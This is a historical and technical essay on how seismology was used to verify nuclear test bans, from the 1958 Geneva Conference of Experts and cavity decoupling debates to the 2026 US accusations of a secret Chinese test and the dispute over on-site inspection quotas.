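The analyst must then work out which wiggles at different stations came from the same event. After RAINIER, the contained underground test of September 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the signals had travelled only 250 miles. Scientists protested, and the commission raised the distance to about 2,300 miles because of a record from Alaska. That record showed many wiggles of similar size within 24 hours, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as RAINIER's. An analyst who did not know when the bomb went off could not have picked out the right wiggle. Computers now do most of this matching, but they still make many mistakes. In one set of data from today's test monitoring network, experts rejected more than 58 per cent of the events that computers had assembled, according to *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit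 Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026).

The arrival times of a P-wave at several stations show roughly where it started. To identify the cause, the experts of 1958 relied on the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing outwards in some directions and pulling inwards in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down.

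A clear downward movement at one station therefore ruled out an explosion. Upward movements at every station were less conclusive, because all the stations might lie in directions where an earthquake had pushed the ground outward. If each station has an even chance of recording an upward movement from an earthquake, five stations will all record one about 3 per cent of the time. The first-motion test could identify some earthquakes but could not prove that there had been an explosion. The CIA's Herbert Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, pointed out that without an on-site inspection, a government could always claim that even a large explosion deep underground had been an earthquake.

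The first-motion method also worked badly in practice. P-waves often emerge from the noise as a gradually growing oscillation. If the noise hides the first small upward swing, an analyst may mistake the downward swing that follows for the start of the wave and conclude that an explosion was an earthquake.

Small explosions are hard to identify partly because their waves are weak and small earthquakes are common. Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale, and each unit down means waves one-tenth the size and roughly ten times as many earthquakes. Lowering a monitoring system's goal from five kilotons to one therefore meant reading fainter first motions from many more events.

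### The Conference of Experts

Before the 1958 conference began, the two governments disagreed about its purpose. President Eisenhower had called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a ban would follow, while American officials thought the experts would find out whether a ban was feasible. The United States sent scientists and three fairly junior diplomatic observers, but the Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior foreign ministry official.

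The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, RAINIER. *Surface Motion from an Underground Detonation* (Swift and Sachs, 1959) records that it had a yield of 1.7 kilotons and took place 900 feet below the surface in Nevada. Its designers had contained the blast to prevent fallout, but two American physicists, Brown and Bethe, warned that containment might also be the most effective way to conceal a test. In April 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe, also relying on RAINIER alone, estimated that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions down to one or two kilotons.

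At Geneva the Soviet scientists argued that theory and experience with chemical explosions could make up for the shortage of data from underground nuclear tests. The Americans thought the RAINIER readings were too inconsistent for that. Scoville recalls that Semenov, a Soviet Nobel laureate, amused the Western scientists by saying that some experimental evidence must be wrong because it conflicted with his theories. The Soviet delegates gradually accepted that identifying explosions was harder than they had said.

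The delegations proposed three networks of control posts.

| Design | Control posts on land | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | Spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the air; existing seismic stations would help with underground tests |
| American | About 650 | Five clear first-motion readings for 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more |
| British | 160–170, plus ten ships | Identification of 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more |

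The Soviet network was too sparse for the first-motion test, since five posts would never get a clear reading from a one-kiloton explosion. Western experts also objected to relying on existing stations, because a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in its own instruments. Yevgeni Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, rejected the American network as too large.

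The Western side then suggested aiming for five kilotons instead of one. Soviet scientists thought 130 posts would be enough for this, but they accepted the British figure shortly before the conference ended. The posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and up to 1,700 kilometres apart in quieter continental areas. Between 15 and 20 of them would be in the Soviet Union, each with at least 30 staff.

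Scoville saw this as a major political concession. He also thought that the Soviet Union was not planning secret tests, because its delegates had pressed for a system that would work for tests as small as one kiloton, and a government that meant to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive one. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the network the delegates first proposed could not have met that standard.

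Even the agreed network would have left up to a tenth of the events above five kilotons unidentified. The Soviet estimate of these unidentified events was 20 a year, and the American estimate was 100. The network would have identified far fewer events below five kilotons, and only a small percentage at one kiloton. The experts agreed that unidentified events might require inspection but left open who would decide when to inspect, and that question became a long political dispute.

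### HARDTACK II

In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States set off eight underground explosions in Nevada as part of the HARDTACK II series. Only two, LOGAN at 5 kilotons and BLANCA at 19, produced enough seismic data to assess the Geneva network. The results were discouraging. American seismologists decided that the seven best stations had recorded unusually strong signals from RAINIER, and they lowered its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. They also concluded that an analyst could trust a first motion only if it was three times as strong as the noise, instead of twice.

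If explosions produced weaker waves than the experts had thought, smaller and more numerous earthquakes could be mistaken for them. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator James Wadsworth told Tsarapkin that there might be ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes equivalent to a given yield as the experts had estimated. The network could identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than 5. The correction to RAINIER's magnitude was smaller than its stated uncertainty of 0.4 units either way. It would have raised the number of comparable earthquakes by only about half, so other revisions must have caused most of the increase.

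Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, estimated for Congress that there would be 100 to 500 ambiguous events a year in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales find that three of his assumptions were too pessimistic. He assumed about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year worldwide, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He thought that a network like the one agreed at Geneva could reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but even a sparser modern network can detect them down to 3 to 3.5. He also overestimated the yield corresponding to a given magnitude.

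Some of this is hindsight, because Romney had only three usable explosions to work from and no good alternative to the first-motion test. But better records soon corrected the estimated number of earthquakes without any new theory. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, also describe the new American information as wrong about how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes.

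Soviet negotiators at first refused to discuss HARDTACK II because the seismographs were not the type specified at Geneva. The Americans replied that their instruments had performed better than the specified ones in a study of small chemical explosions. When the two sides' scientists met again in Geneva in late 1959, the Soviets raised more serious objections. Fewer than 30 of the stations that had recorded LOGAN and BLANCA had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and some of those were in the "shadow zone".

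The shadow zone lies about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an earthquake or explosion. A layer deep in the Earth slows the P-waves that would otherwise surface there, spreading them out and making them faint. They are strong again beyond 2,000 kilometres. The Soviet scientists wanted to leave out readings from this zone. The Americans wanted to average all the readings, which gave the two explosions lower magnitudes.

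The lower magnitudes supported the American case that many earthquakes could be mistaken for tests. Romney's formula gives a 19-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 4.75, but a formula based on many later Nevada tests gives about 4.95. The Soviet scientists were therefore right that the American values were too low, although this does not show that the shadow zone was the only reason. The delegations also had to consider decoupling, which weakens the signal by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. They reached no joint conclusion, and each attached its own statement to the report.

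### The Berkner Panel and Project VELA

The White House had already asked American scientists how to improve the network without adding more staffed posts. The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), better known as the Berkner Panel after its chairman, Lloyd Berkner, met in Washington on 6 and 7 January. Bethe and Romney were both members. The panel noted that the Geneva network relied mainly on a single measurement, the direction of first motion, and it proposed four improvements:

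- Each control post could have 100 seismometers instead of 10, which would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times as clear against the noise.
- Seismometers several thousand feet down boreholes might detect signals ten times weaker than those at the surface could.
- Unstaffed stations 170 kilometres apart could fill the gaps between control posts in earthquake regions. An average of nine stations would then record a clear first motion from a one-kiloton explosion.
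- Analysts could also study surface waves, which spread over the ground like ripples on a pond. The panel conservatively estimated that these would identify 25 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more.

The unstaffed stations would have been the most awkward politically. The panel calculated that there would be 35 of them for each main post, and that crews would have to visit each one every 30 to 60 days. In a later report, the panel estimated that the stations could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events. But a closed country that was reluctant to accept 20 foreign posts was unlikely to welcome hundreds of automatic ones. The panel also warned that somebody might occasionally feed the stations false signals.

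The panel's recommendations for research had more effect. Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology, and the panel proposed about $18 million a year for improvements, plus more for test explosions. The money went into Project VELA, a programme of the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency that began in 1959. The project paid for a standardized network of about 125 seismic stations, mostly outside the United States. The National Academy of Sciences later credited the programme with much of the growth of seismology over two decades.

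By July 1962 VELA scientists had found that earlier estimates of Soviet earthquakes, extrapolated from records for 1932 and 1936, were much too high. More recent data reduced the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and the estimate for those above magnitude 4 from 600 to about 170. American officials now expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year. Placing seismometers in deep boreholes also made them five to ten times as sensitive.

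In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called GNOME in a salt formation in New Mexico. Scientists had expected salt to produce weaker signals than the volcanic tuff of Nevada, but GNOME's signals were stronger than those of the five-kiloton LOGAN explosion and reached Japan and Sweden. The seismic data also placed GNOME at a depth of about 130 kilometres, when its real depth was about 350 metres. Under rules the Soviet Union had proposed in 1960, an event that deep would have counted as an earthquake and been exempt from inspection. The estimated location was also wrong, which put the explosion outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors could have searched.

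Seismic waves travel through the crust at different speeds in different regions, and analysts had not allowed for this. They could correct for it where they had already recorded explosions at known locations, but they had few such records for the Soviet Union.

Actual tests abroad were more encouraging. On 2 February 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission announced a Soviet underground explosion that had taken place that day. In July Arthur Dean, the American delegate in Geneva, said it "might become possible to dispense with" international control stations, according to *Towards a Test Ban*, published in The Harvard Crimson in 1963. The Kennedy administration quickly disowned the remark. The Americans estimated the February explosion at 40 to 50 kilotons, so identifying it quickly gave little indication of how well the system would identify a five-kiloton test.

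### The yield behind magnitude 4.75

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, the level it thought a network could adequately monitor. The Soviet Union accepted the figure in March, on condition that both sides also observed a moratorium on smaller tests. American experts believed that this magnitude corresponded to 19 or 20 kilotons.

The table gives three formulas that relate magnitude, *m*, to yield in kilotons, *Y*, and the yield each one gives at magnitude 4.75. Logarithms are to base 10.

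| Source of the formula | Formula | Log *Y* when *m* = 4.75 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney's early estimate | *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y* | 0.85 ÷ (2/3) = 1.275 | 19 kt |
| Later data from Nevada | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | 0.83 ÷ 0.81 = 1.02 | About 10 kt |
| Later data from East Kazakhstan | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 | 2.5 kt |

The same explosion produces different magnitudes in different places because some rock passes more of the explosion's energy into seismic waves and some paths weaken the waves more. Although the proposed limit was the same for both countries, it would have let the United States test up to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but the Soviet Union only up to 2.5 kilotons at its main site in East Kazakhstan. Soviet designers could have reduced the difference by testing in softer ground, since VELA scientists found that an explosion in loose alluvium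 produced a signal only a fourteenth as strong as one in granite. But such an explosion would probably have left a visible crater.

The mistake also made a ban look harder to monitor than it was. American officials thought that a Soviet explosion of nearly 19 kilotons might register just below magnitude 4.75. In the hard rock of East Kazakhstan, an explosion of that magnitude would have been closer to 2.5 kilotons.

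An early clue came in March 1960, when the Soviet Union exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from five kilotons under RAINIER's conditions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, refused to accept this without more details. Richards and Zavales would now expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5, so the Soviet report was probably accurate.

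A limit in kilotons would have caused a different problem, because the yield estimated from a given magnitude depends on the test site. In 1974 the two countries signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. The East Kazakhstan formula gives a lawful 150-kiloton test a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and mistake the test for a serious violation. Accusations of cheating and mutual distrust kept the treaty out of force until 1990, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP.

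### Comparing surface waves with P-waves

Seismologists solved most of the identification problem by comparing the strength of an event's surface waves with that of its P-waves. A P-wave recorded far away typically oscillates about once a second, and a surface wave about once every 20 seconds. An explosion is brief and compact, so its surface waves are weak relative to its P-waves. An earthquake moves rock along a stretch of fault that is often kilometres long, which produces much stronger surface waves for the same P-wave strength.

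In June 1963, a month before the Moscow test ban talks, James Brune and two colleagues published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions in California and Nevada. Among events whose faster waves were the same size, most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from any explosion. Other seismologists turned this into a general test using two magnitudes, *m*b for the P-wave and *M*s for the surface waves. An American explosion in the Aleutian Islands in 1965 had an *M*s of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same *m*b would have had an *M*s of about 6.1.

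This method avoids the main weakness of the first-motion test, which depends on reading the first tiny movement of a trace. By 1971 it was working on Nevada events below *m*b 4. Later work showed that analysts could dismiss 90 per cent of all events worldwide at *m*b 4.5 or above as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea, and could identify the rest by comparing the two magnitudes.

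In 1959 the Berkner Panel recommended studying surface waves, but it had little data and no instruments designed for the purpose, so negotiators spent the next four years arguing mainly about P-waves. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the level of monitoring that Washington wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. They estimate that the network would have extended monitoring down to magnitude 3 instead of 4, about a tenfold improvement. Their conclusion is convincing for tests that a government does not try to disguise, but it leaves open how well the network would have worked against deliberate evasion.

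### Monitoring today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna already runs a global monitoring system, with 307 of 337 planned facilities certified. In February 2026 the organisation stated that the system could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026), a tenth of the five-kiloton goal of 1958. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

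Much smaller events can still cause disputes like the one in 1959. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test near its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. The monitoring organisation first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, then reported two very small events 12 seconds apart whose cause it could not determine.

According to Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR estimated the strength of the seismic events at only 3 to 15 tonnes. It noted that only one station, in Kazakhstan, had recorded them, and it did not rule out small earthquakes. SWP takes the American accusation more seriously, arguing that the signals resembled neither an earthquake nor ordinary mining and might have come from a larger explosion in a cavity, but it calls the evidence inconclusive.

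Kitov estimates that the official catalogue for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4, well above the 2.75 that American officials reported for the event. Analysts can find smaller events by searching seismic records for signals with the same shape as those from earlier events nearby. Kitov used this method on three days of data around the alleged test and found 30 possible events, compared with one in the official catalogue. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industrial work, but analysts had not yet checked them individually. Once the 1996 treaty enters into force, it would allow a member to request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event.

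## Hidden tests in underground cavities

By the late 1960s seismologists could identify most underground explosions that nobody had tried to disguise. Deliberate concealment was a separate problem. It had entered the test ban debate in early 1959, when Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a government could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling.

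### How a cavity weakens the signal

In an ordinary underground test, engineers tamp the device, packing it tightly into the rock. The explosion vaporises the nearest rock and crushes or cracks the rock further out. Beyond this damaged zone the rock is elastic, so it gives way slightly under the pressure and then springs back. The outward push at the edge of the damaged zone produces the seismic waves, which are stronger when the zone is larger.

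In a big cavity, the hot gas first spreads through empty space, so it puts much less pressure on the walls. If the pressure is low enough, the walls stay elastic and no damaged zone forms. The rock moves only slightly, and most of the energy stays in the cavity as heat.

The pressure depends on the energy per cubic metre, so a device with eight times the yield needs a cavity with eight times the volume, or twice the radius. *Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt* estimates how much a nuclear explosion's signal shrinks in salt cavities of different sizes. The table scales those cavities up for a 20-kiloton test.

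| Cavity radius for 1 kiloton | Signal weaker by a factor of | Radius for 20 kilotons | Volume for 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m or more | Near 200 | At least 109 m | At least 5.4 million m³ |
| 20 m | About 50 | 54 m | 670,000 m³ |
| 10 m | Less than 3 | 27 m | 84,000 m³ |

Latter's own figure was higher. He thought a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, which would hide all but the very largest tests. The Berkner Panel, which was then studying how to improve the Geneva network, concluded in March 1959 that a government could probably reduce a test's apparent yield tenfold, depending on the rock. Apparent yield is what an analyst would infer by assuming that the explosion was tamped. If the strength of the waves is proportional to yield, a 20-kiloton test would look like this:

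Latter: 20 ÷ 300 = 0.067 kilotons, or 67 tons

Berkner Panel: 20 ÷ 10 = 2 kilotons

Either result would have put the test below the five kilotons for which the experts had designed the Geneva network. The largest test that could give the seismic signal of a five-kiloton one would be 50 kilotons by the panel's estimate and 1,500 by Latter's. But by the table's figures, fully decoupling 1,500 kilotons would take a spherical hole more than 900 metres across, so Latter's factor could not have applied to tests that large in practice.

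According to *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, the factor of 300 came from comparing the calculated signal from a 1.7-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity with the measured signal from RAINIER, a tamped explosion in volcanic tuff. Part of the difference could therefore have come from the type of rock rather than the cavity.

### The "big hole" at Geneva

Edward Teller, the physicist who promoted the hydrogen bomb, had complained in 1958 that Hans Bethe's panel on monitoring ignored deliberate evasion. He and other critics made the same complaint about that summer's Conference of Experts. Latter's theory gave them a specific method of evasion to cite.

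Bethe supported a test ban, but he and Latter presented the theory when Soviet, American and British scientists met in Geneva in late 1959. Bethe later recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole" (quoted in Richards and Zavales), because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Soviet delegates asked why a country that seriously wanted an agreement would spend time and money on ways to get around it.

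This was a fair question about motives, but it did not address the physics. After several meetings, the Soviet scientists accepted the theory but insisted that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The British reported that small TNT explosions in cavities that summer seemed to support the theory. The participants could not agree on any way to counter the method.

### Testing the theory

In March 1960 the United States tested decoupling in Project COWBOY, using chemical explosives in a salt dome, a large underground column of salt. It fired eight shots in two spherical cavities and nine tamped shots for comparison. The cavities weakened the signal, but by a factor of less than 300. COWBOY may have understated how well a nuclear explosion could be decoupled, since the later salt study found that chemical explosions decouple about four times less well than nuclear ones in a cavity of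 moderate size.

A nuclear trial took much longer. Project DRIBBLE was to include six explosions, some tamped and some decoupled, but it ran out of money after the exploratory drilling. When work resumed in September 1962, the planners expected to need a year and $3.2 million to make a cavity for a shot of only 100 tons. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig the cavity.

The Americans instead made a cavity by exploding SALMON, a tamped device of 5.3 kilotons, in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi, on 22 October 1964. On 3 December 1966 they fired STERLING, of 0.38 kilotons, in that cavity, according to *The Nuclear Testing Program*. Seismologists who compared the two found that the cavity had reduced STERLING's signal by a factor of about 70, to that of a tamped explosion of roughly five tons. A 20-kiloton test decoupled as well as STERLING would look like a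 tamped explosion of about 290 tons. Latter was right that a cavity would muffle an explosion, but he had overestimated the effect.

The Soviet Union ran a similar pair of tests at Azgir in Kazakhstan. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* dates the tamped explosion to December 1971 and the one in the resulting cavity to March 1976. The second device was too large for the cavity to decouple it fully, and Western estimates usually say the seismic signal was reduced by a factor of 12 to 15. Kitov writes that seismographs outside the Soviet Union missed the second explosion, but other seismologists have used foreign records to estimate its magnitude at about 4, which suggests that some of those seismographs detected it.

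### What an evader would need

A government that wanted to use decoupling under a test ban would need a suitable place to dig. Salt is the best material because engineers can hollow it out by pumping in water and removing the brine, a technique that already existed in 1960. A tunnel in harder rock is easier to explain away but less effective. Kitov estimates from chemical explosions that elongated cavities reduce the seismic signal by a factor of only 5 to 10. Using a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion would avoid the digging, but making a new one during the ban would require a tamped explosion first.

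A country hiding a test this way would also have to dispose of the salt it dug out. Reducing the seismic signal of a 20-kiloton test about 50-fold would require removing 670,000 cubic metres of salt, or nearly 1.5 million tonnes. Dissolving it would produce several million cubic metres of brine, which would have to go into a river, the sea or deep wells. A one-kiloton test would require removing only a twentieth as much salt, which a salt works could plausibly hide.

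The cavity must also contain the explosion's radioactive gas. Kitov warns that gas can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that no seismograph detected. Thick salt seals much better, but monitors could then concentrate their search on regions with large salt deposits.

The evader would also have to predict the yield of an untried device, which governments run tests partly to learn. In an extreme case, a device designed for one kiloton, in a cavity of 40 metres' radius, might produce eight. The cavity would then be half as wide as it should be, and by the table's figures the apparent yield would rise from about 5 tons to 160.

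A country testing in secret would have to hide all this from defectors, spies and aerial cameras. DRIBBLE's engineers did not need to work in secret, but they still could not finish a cavity for a 100-ton explosion on time.

Finally, a single test would rarely be worth the trouble, and the risk of exposure grows with each additional test. If each test has a chance *p* of exposure, the chance that at least one of *n* tests is exposed is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 10 per cent chance each time, the risk over ten tests is 65 per cent. This assumes that the risks are independent. A government that has found a good site and method might be able to reuse them at less risk than the formula implies.

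### The argument from possible evasion

Opponents of a comprehensive ban argued from decoupling to the conclusion that no such ban could be verified. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A government can hide a nuclear explosion in a cavity from foreign instruments.
2. The Soviet government would do so if it could.
3. Its hidden tests would give it a dangerous advantage over a country that kept the ban.
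4. A ban is verifiable only if it leaves no way to cheat unseen.

Teller supported the argument with a comparison to Prohibition, writing that in a contest with the police "the bootlegger has a great advantage". The bootlegger can pick the time and place, while the police have to watch everywhere. But a bootlegger who is caught pays a fine and may start again, whereas a government caught testing would lose the treaty, and its rival could then test openly.

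COWBOY and STERLING showed that hiding a small explosion was physically possible, but it was harder to know whether the Soviet government would try. The Soviet government had secretly prepared its September 1961 test series during the moratorium, which shows that it was willing to exploit a pause, but it carried out most of those tests in the open air.

The critics had some official support for their claim about military advantage. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, estimated that the monitoring system in the American draft treaty could detect tests in tuff down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons. Nitze said the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design below that limit, even without a cavity. But in 1958 Bethe's panel had judged the risks of a ban small and warned that continued testing by both sides would erode the American lead.

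The weakest premise is that a ban must leave no way to cheat. No monitoring system can meet that standard, so it would rule out almost any arms agreement, however small the possible violation. Burr and Montford recount that Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state from 1959, was willing to accept an "imperfect" system because he thought it would discourage cheating. On this view, a ban should be judged by the chance that a government could run enough undetected tests, at high enough yields, to gain something militarily useful.

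Uncertainty about decoupling also made evasion riskier. In 1960 a Soviet planner would have had to choose between predictions of a tenfold and a 300-fold reduction in the seismic signal, with no nuclear test of decoupling to guide him. The Americans' own prediction for GNOME, a 1961 nuclear test in salt, proved badly wrong. During a ban, a government could not safely test how well decoupling worked.

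This reply, however, depends on the chance of exposure, which nobody could measure because successful cheating leaves no record. In the example above, all ten tests would still go undetected 35 per cent of the time, which would hardly have reassured the American military chiefs. Daley notes that opponents of a test ban assumed the most favourable geology and containment for an evader, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the work and the consequences of being caught. In March 1963 the seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200, nearly three times the factor later measured in STERLING.

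### Accusations in 2025 and 2026

The same argument returned after President Trump called in October 2025 for American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Days later, Trump said in a television interview that Russia and China were secretly testing underground. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned American tests would produce no mushroom clouds. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Wright was referring to subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives shock plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

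On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had used decoupling to hide nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. Japan Today reported that he also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. American officials did not give a yield for the 2020 event.

A weak seismic signal cannot by itself establish that a country secretly tested a nuclear weapon in a cavity. Suppose the signal was as strong as that from a tamped explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes. If a cavity had weakened the waves tenfold, the real yield would have been between 30 and 150 tonnes. With the factor of 70 from the STERLING test, the range becomes 210 to 1,050 tonnes. But a small earthquake or a modest chemical explosion would also produce a weak signal, so the possibility of decoupling makes an accusation of secret testing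 hard to refute without making it more likely to be true.

China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to create an excuse for new American tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). In an interview published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the test ban organisation's first statement, that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. This helped China's case less than Li suggested, because the same statement (CTBTO, 2026) could not rule out a test below the network's limit of about 500 tonnes. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied that either Russia or China had tested, according to torre.news' *US ramps up nuclear claims against China*.

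Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said on 17 February that there was very little chance the signal was anything but a single explosion, and that it resembled neither mining nor an earthquake, RBC-Ukraine reported. The CTBTO published coordinates the same day that placed the two tiny events its network had recorded about 60 kilometres apart, although locations for such faint events are very uncertain. The seismologist Steven Gibbons also found an earlier signal, from a similar direction, in the record that the Americans had labelled an explosion, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. A test could still have taken place, but the single explosion Yeaw described would not explain a second event.

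No other government had confirmed the accusation as of mid-February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by PISM, a Polish research institute. The Wall Street Journal revealed in September that Washington had continued to press the accusation in confidential talks with Beijing.

On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests. NNSA (2026) compared decoupling, which makes an explosion look smaller to seismometers, to stealth technology, which makes an aircraft look smaller on radar. The researchers recorded ground motion, sound and electromagnetic signals, and sampled tracer gases. These measurements could help expose a test whose seismic waves are too weak to identify.

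Foreign visitors could look for other evidence, such as a cavity or leaking gas. Inspections under the 1996 test ban treaty cannot begin until nine more states ratify it. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). In October, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration was seeking a separate arrangement with China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

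## The dispute over the number of on-site inspections

Under a comprehensive test ban, seismographs would have left some tremors unexplained, and foreign inspectors would have visited the sites of a few of them. The United States and Britain argued with the Soviet Union about the number of inspections for most of the period from 1959 to 1963. By April 1963 the two Western powers wanted seven a year in the Soviet Union, which had offered three at most. The two sides had also not settled several other terms of inspection.

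### What an inspection would have involved

In January 1963 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, held private talks with Semyon Tsarapkin and Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the UN. Foster's outline of an inspection survives with an American record of the talks, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

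The executive officer of an international control organisation would first examine the events that seismic stations had located but not identified. He would exclude many as natural because they were very deep, lay under deep ocean, or came shortly before or after a larger earthquake. He would certify the rest as eligible for inspection. The United States and Britain would choose which certified events to inspect in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union would choose which to inspect on American and British territory. The host government could not object unless the year's quota had run out.

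The team would fly low over the area and search the ground for radioactive debris or other traces of an explosion, drilling if necessary. A well-contained test leaves most of its debris deep underground, in a zone perhaps only tens of metres across, so the inspectors would need a good idea of where to drill. Host-country observers would watch them work, and the two sides could agree on special rules for sensitive military areas. Half the team, including its leader, would be American or British, and the other half would come from countries outside both blocs. The United States would also accept a team that the executive officer picked from many countries, excluding the host.

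The size of the search area depended on how accurately the stations could locate a tremor. In 1961 the United States had proposed areas of 200 or 500 square kilometres, assuming 19 international stations in the Soviet Union. With fewer stations, Foster expected to need 700 to 800 square kilometres, a circle about 15 kilometres in radius. Soviet resistance to foreign stations therefore made each inspection more intrusive and less likely to succeed.

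### From a veto to a quota

The 1958 Conference of Experts did not settle who would decide when to inspect. Western governments wanted an inspection whenever instruments could not identify a suspicious event. The Soviet Union wanted a control commission to consider each case, with a veto for every member. A government that had tested in secret could then have blocked the inspection that would expose it. But the Western rule would have committed the Soviet Union to an unknown number of inspections. An American seismologist was then predicting hundreds of ambiguous events a year in the Soviet Union and China.

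A fixed yearly quota avoided both problems. Historians usually credit the idea to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, who visited Moscow in early 1959. That April Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev that the Soviet position on controls left no basis for a full agreement, and suggested first banning tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev replied on 15 May that if the two sides agreed on a number of inspections in advance, the commission would not need to vote on them. He named no figure but thought that "no large number would be necessary", because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect", as Burr and Montford recount.

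Some American officials held similar views. In March, Christian Herter had told colleagues that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". But they estimated that this would take a very large number of inspections. At a meeting in June, officials discussed a quota of 100 inspections a year, and John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought even that was slightly too few. In July, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 events a year to have a real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons. That figure relied on the inflated earthquake estimates of 1959.

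The Soviet delegation said the number of inspections should be a political decision, while the West wanted technical criteria to determine it. The two sides also disputed those criteria. In late 1959 Soviet scientists proposed treating a tremor as an earthquake if it came from a densely populated area or from deeper than drilling could reach. They would have allowed inspection only of events with positive signs of an explosion. Western scientists replied that seismology could not provide such signs. The Soviet scientists complained that the Western criteria would have made most recorded events open to inspection.

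### The threshold proposals of 1960

The American proposal of 11 February 1960, to limit the ban on underground tests to those above magnitude 4.75, would have reduced the number of tremors in dispute. In it, the United States also accepted a numerical quota of inspections. In May senior American officials agreed to ask for inspections of 20 per cent of the unidentified events above the limit, or about 20 a year. Richards and Zavales put the share at 30 per cent, but Arthur Dean also gave the ratio as one in five.

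Tsarapkin first answered with temporary criteria for a comprehensive ban. Inspectors could visit an event if the stations had located it to within an area of 200 square kilometres. They could not visit if it was more than 60 kilometres deep, if it was under the ocean and had sent no sound waves through the water, or if analysts showed within 48 hours that it was a foreshock or aftershock. These rules resembled the ones Foster would list three years later, so the two sides differed little on which events to exclude.

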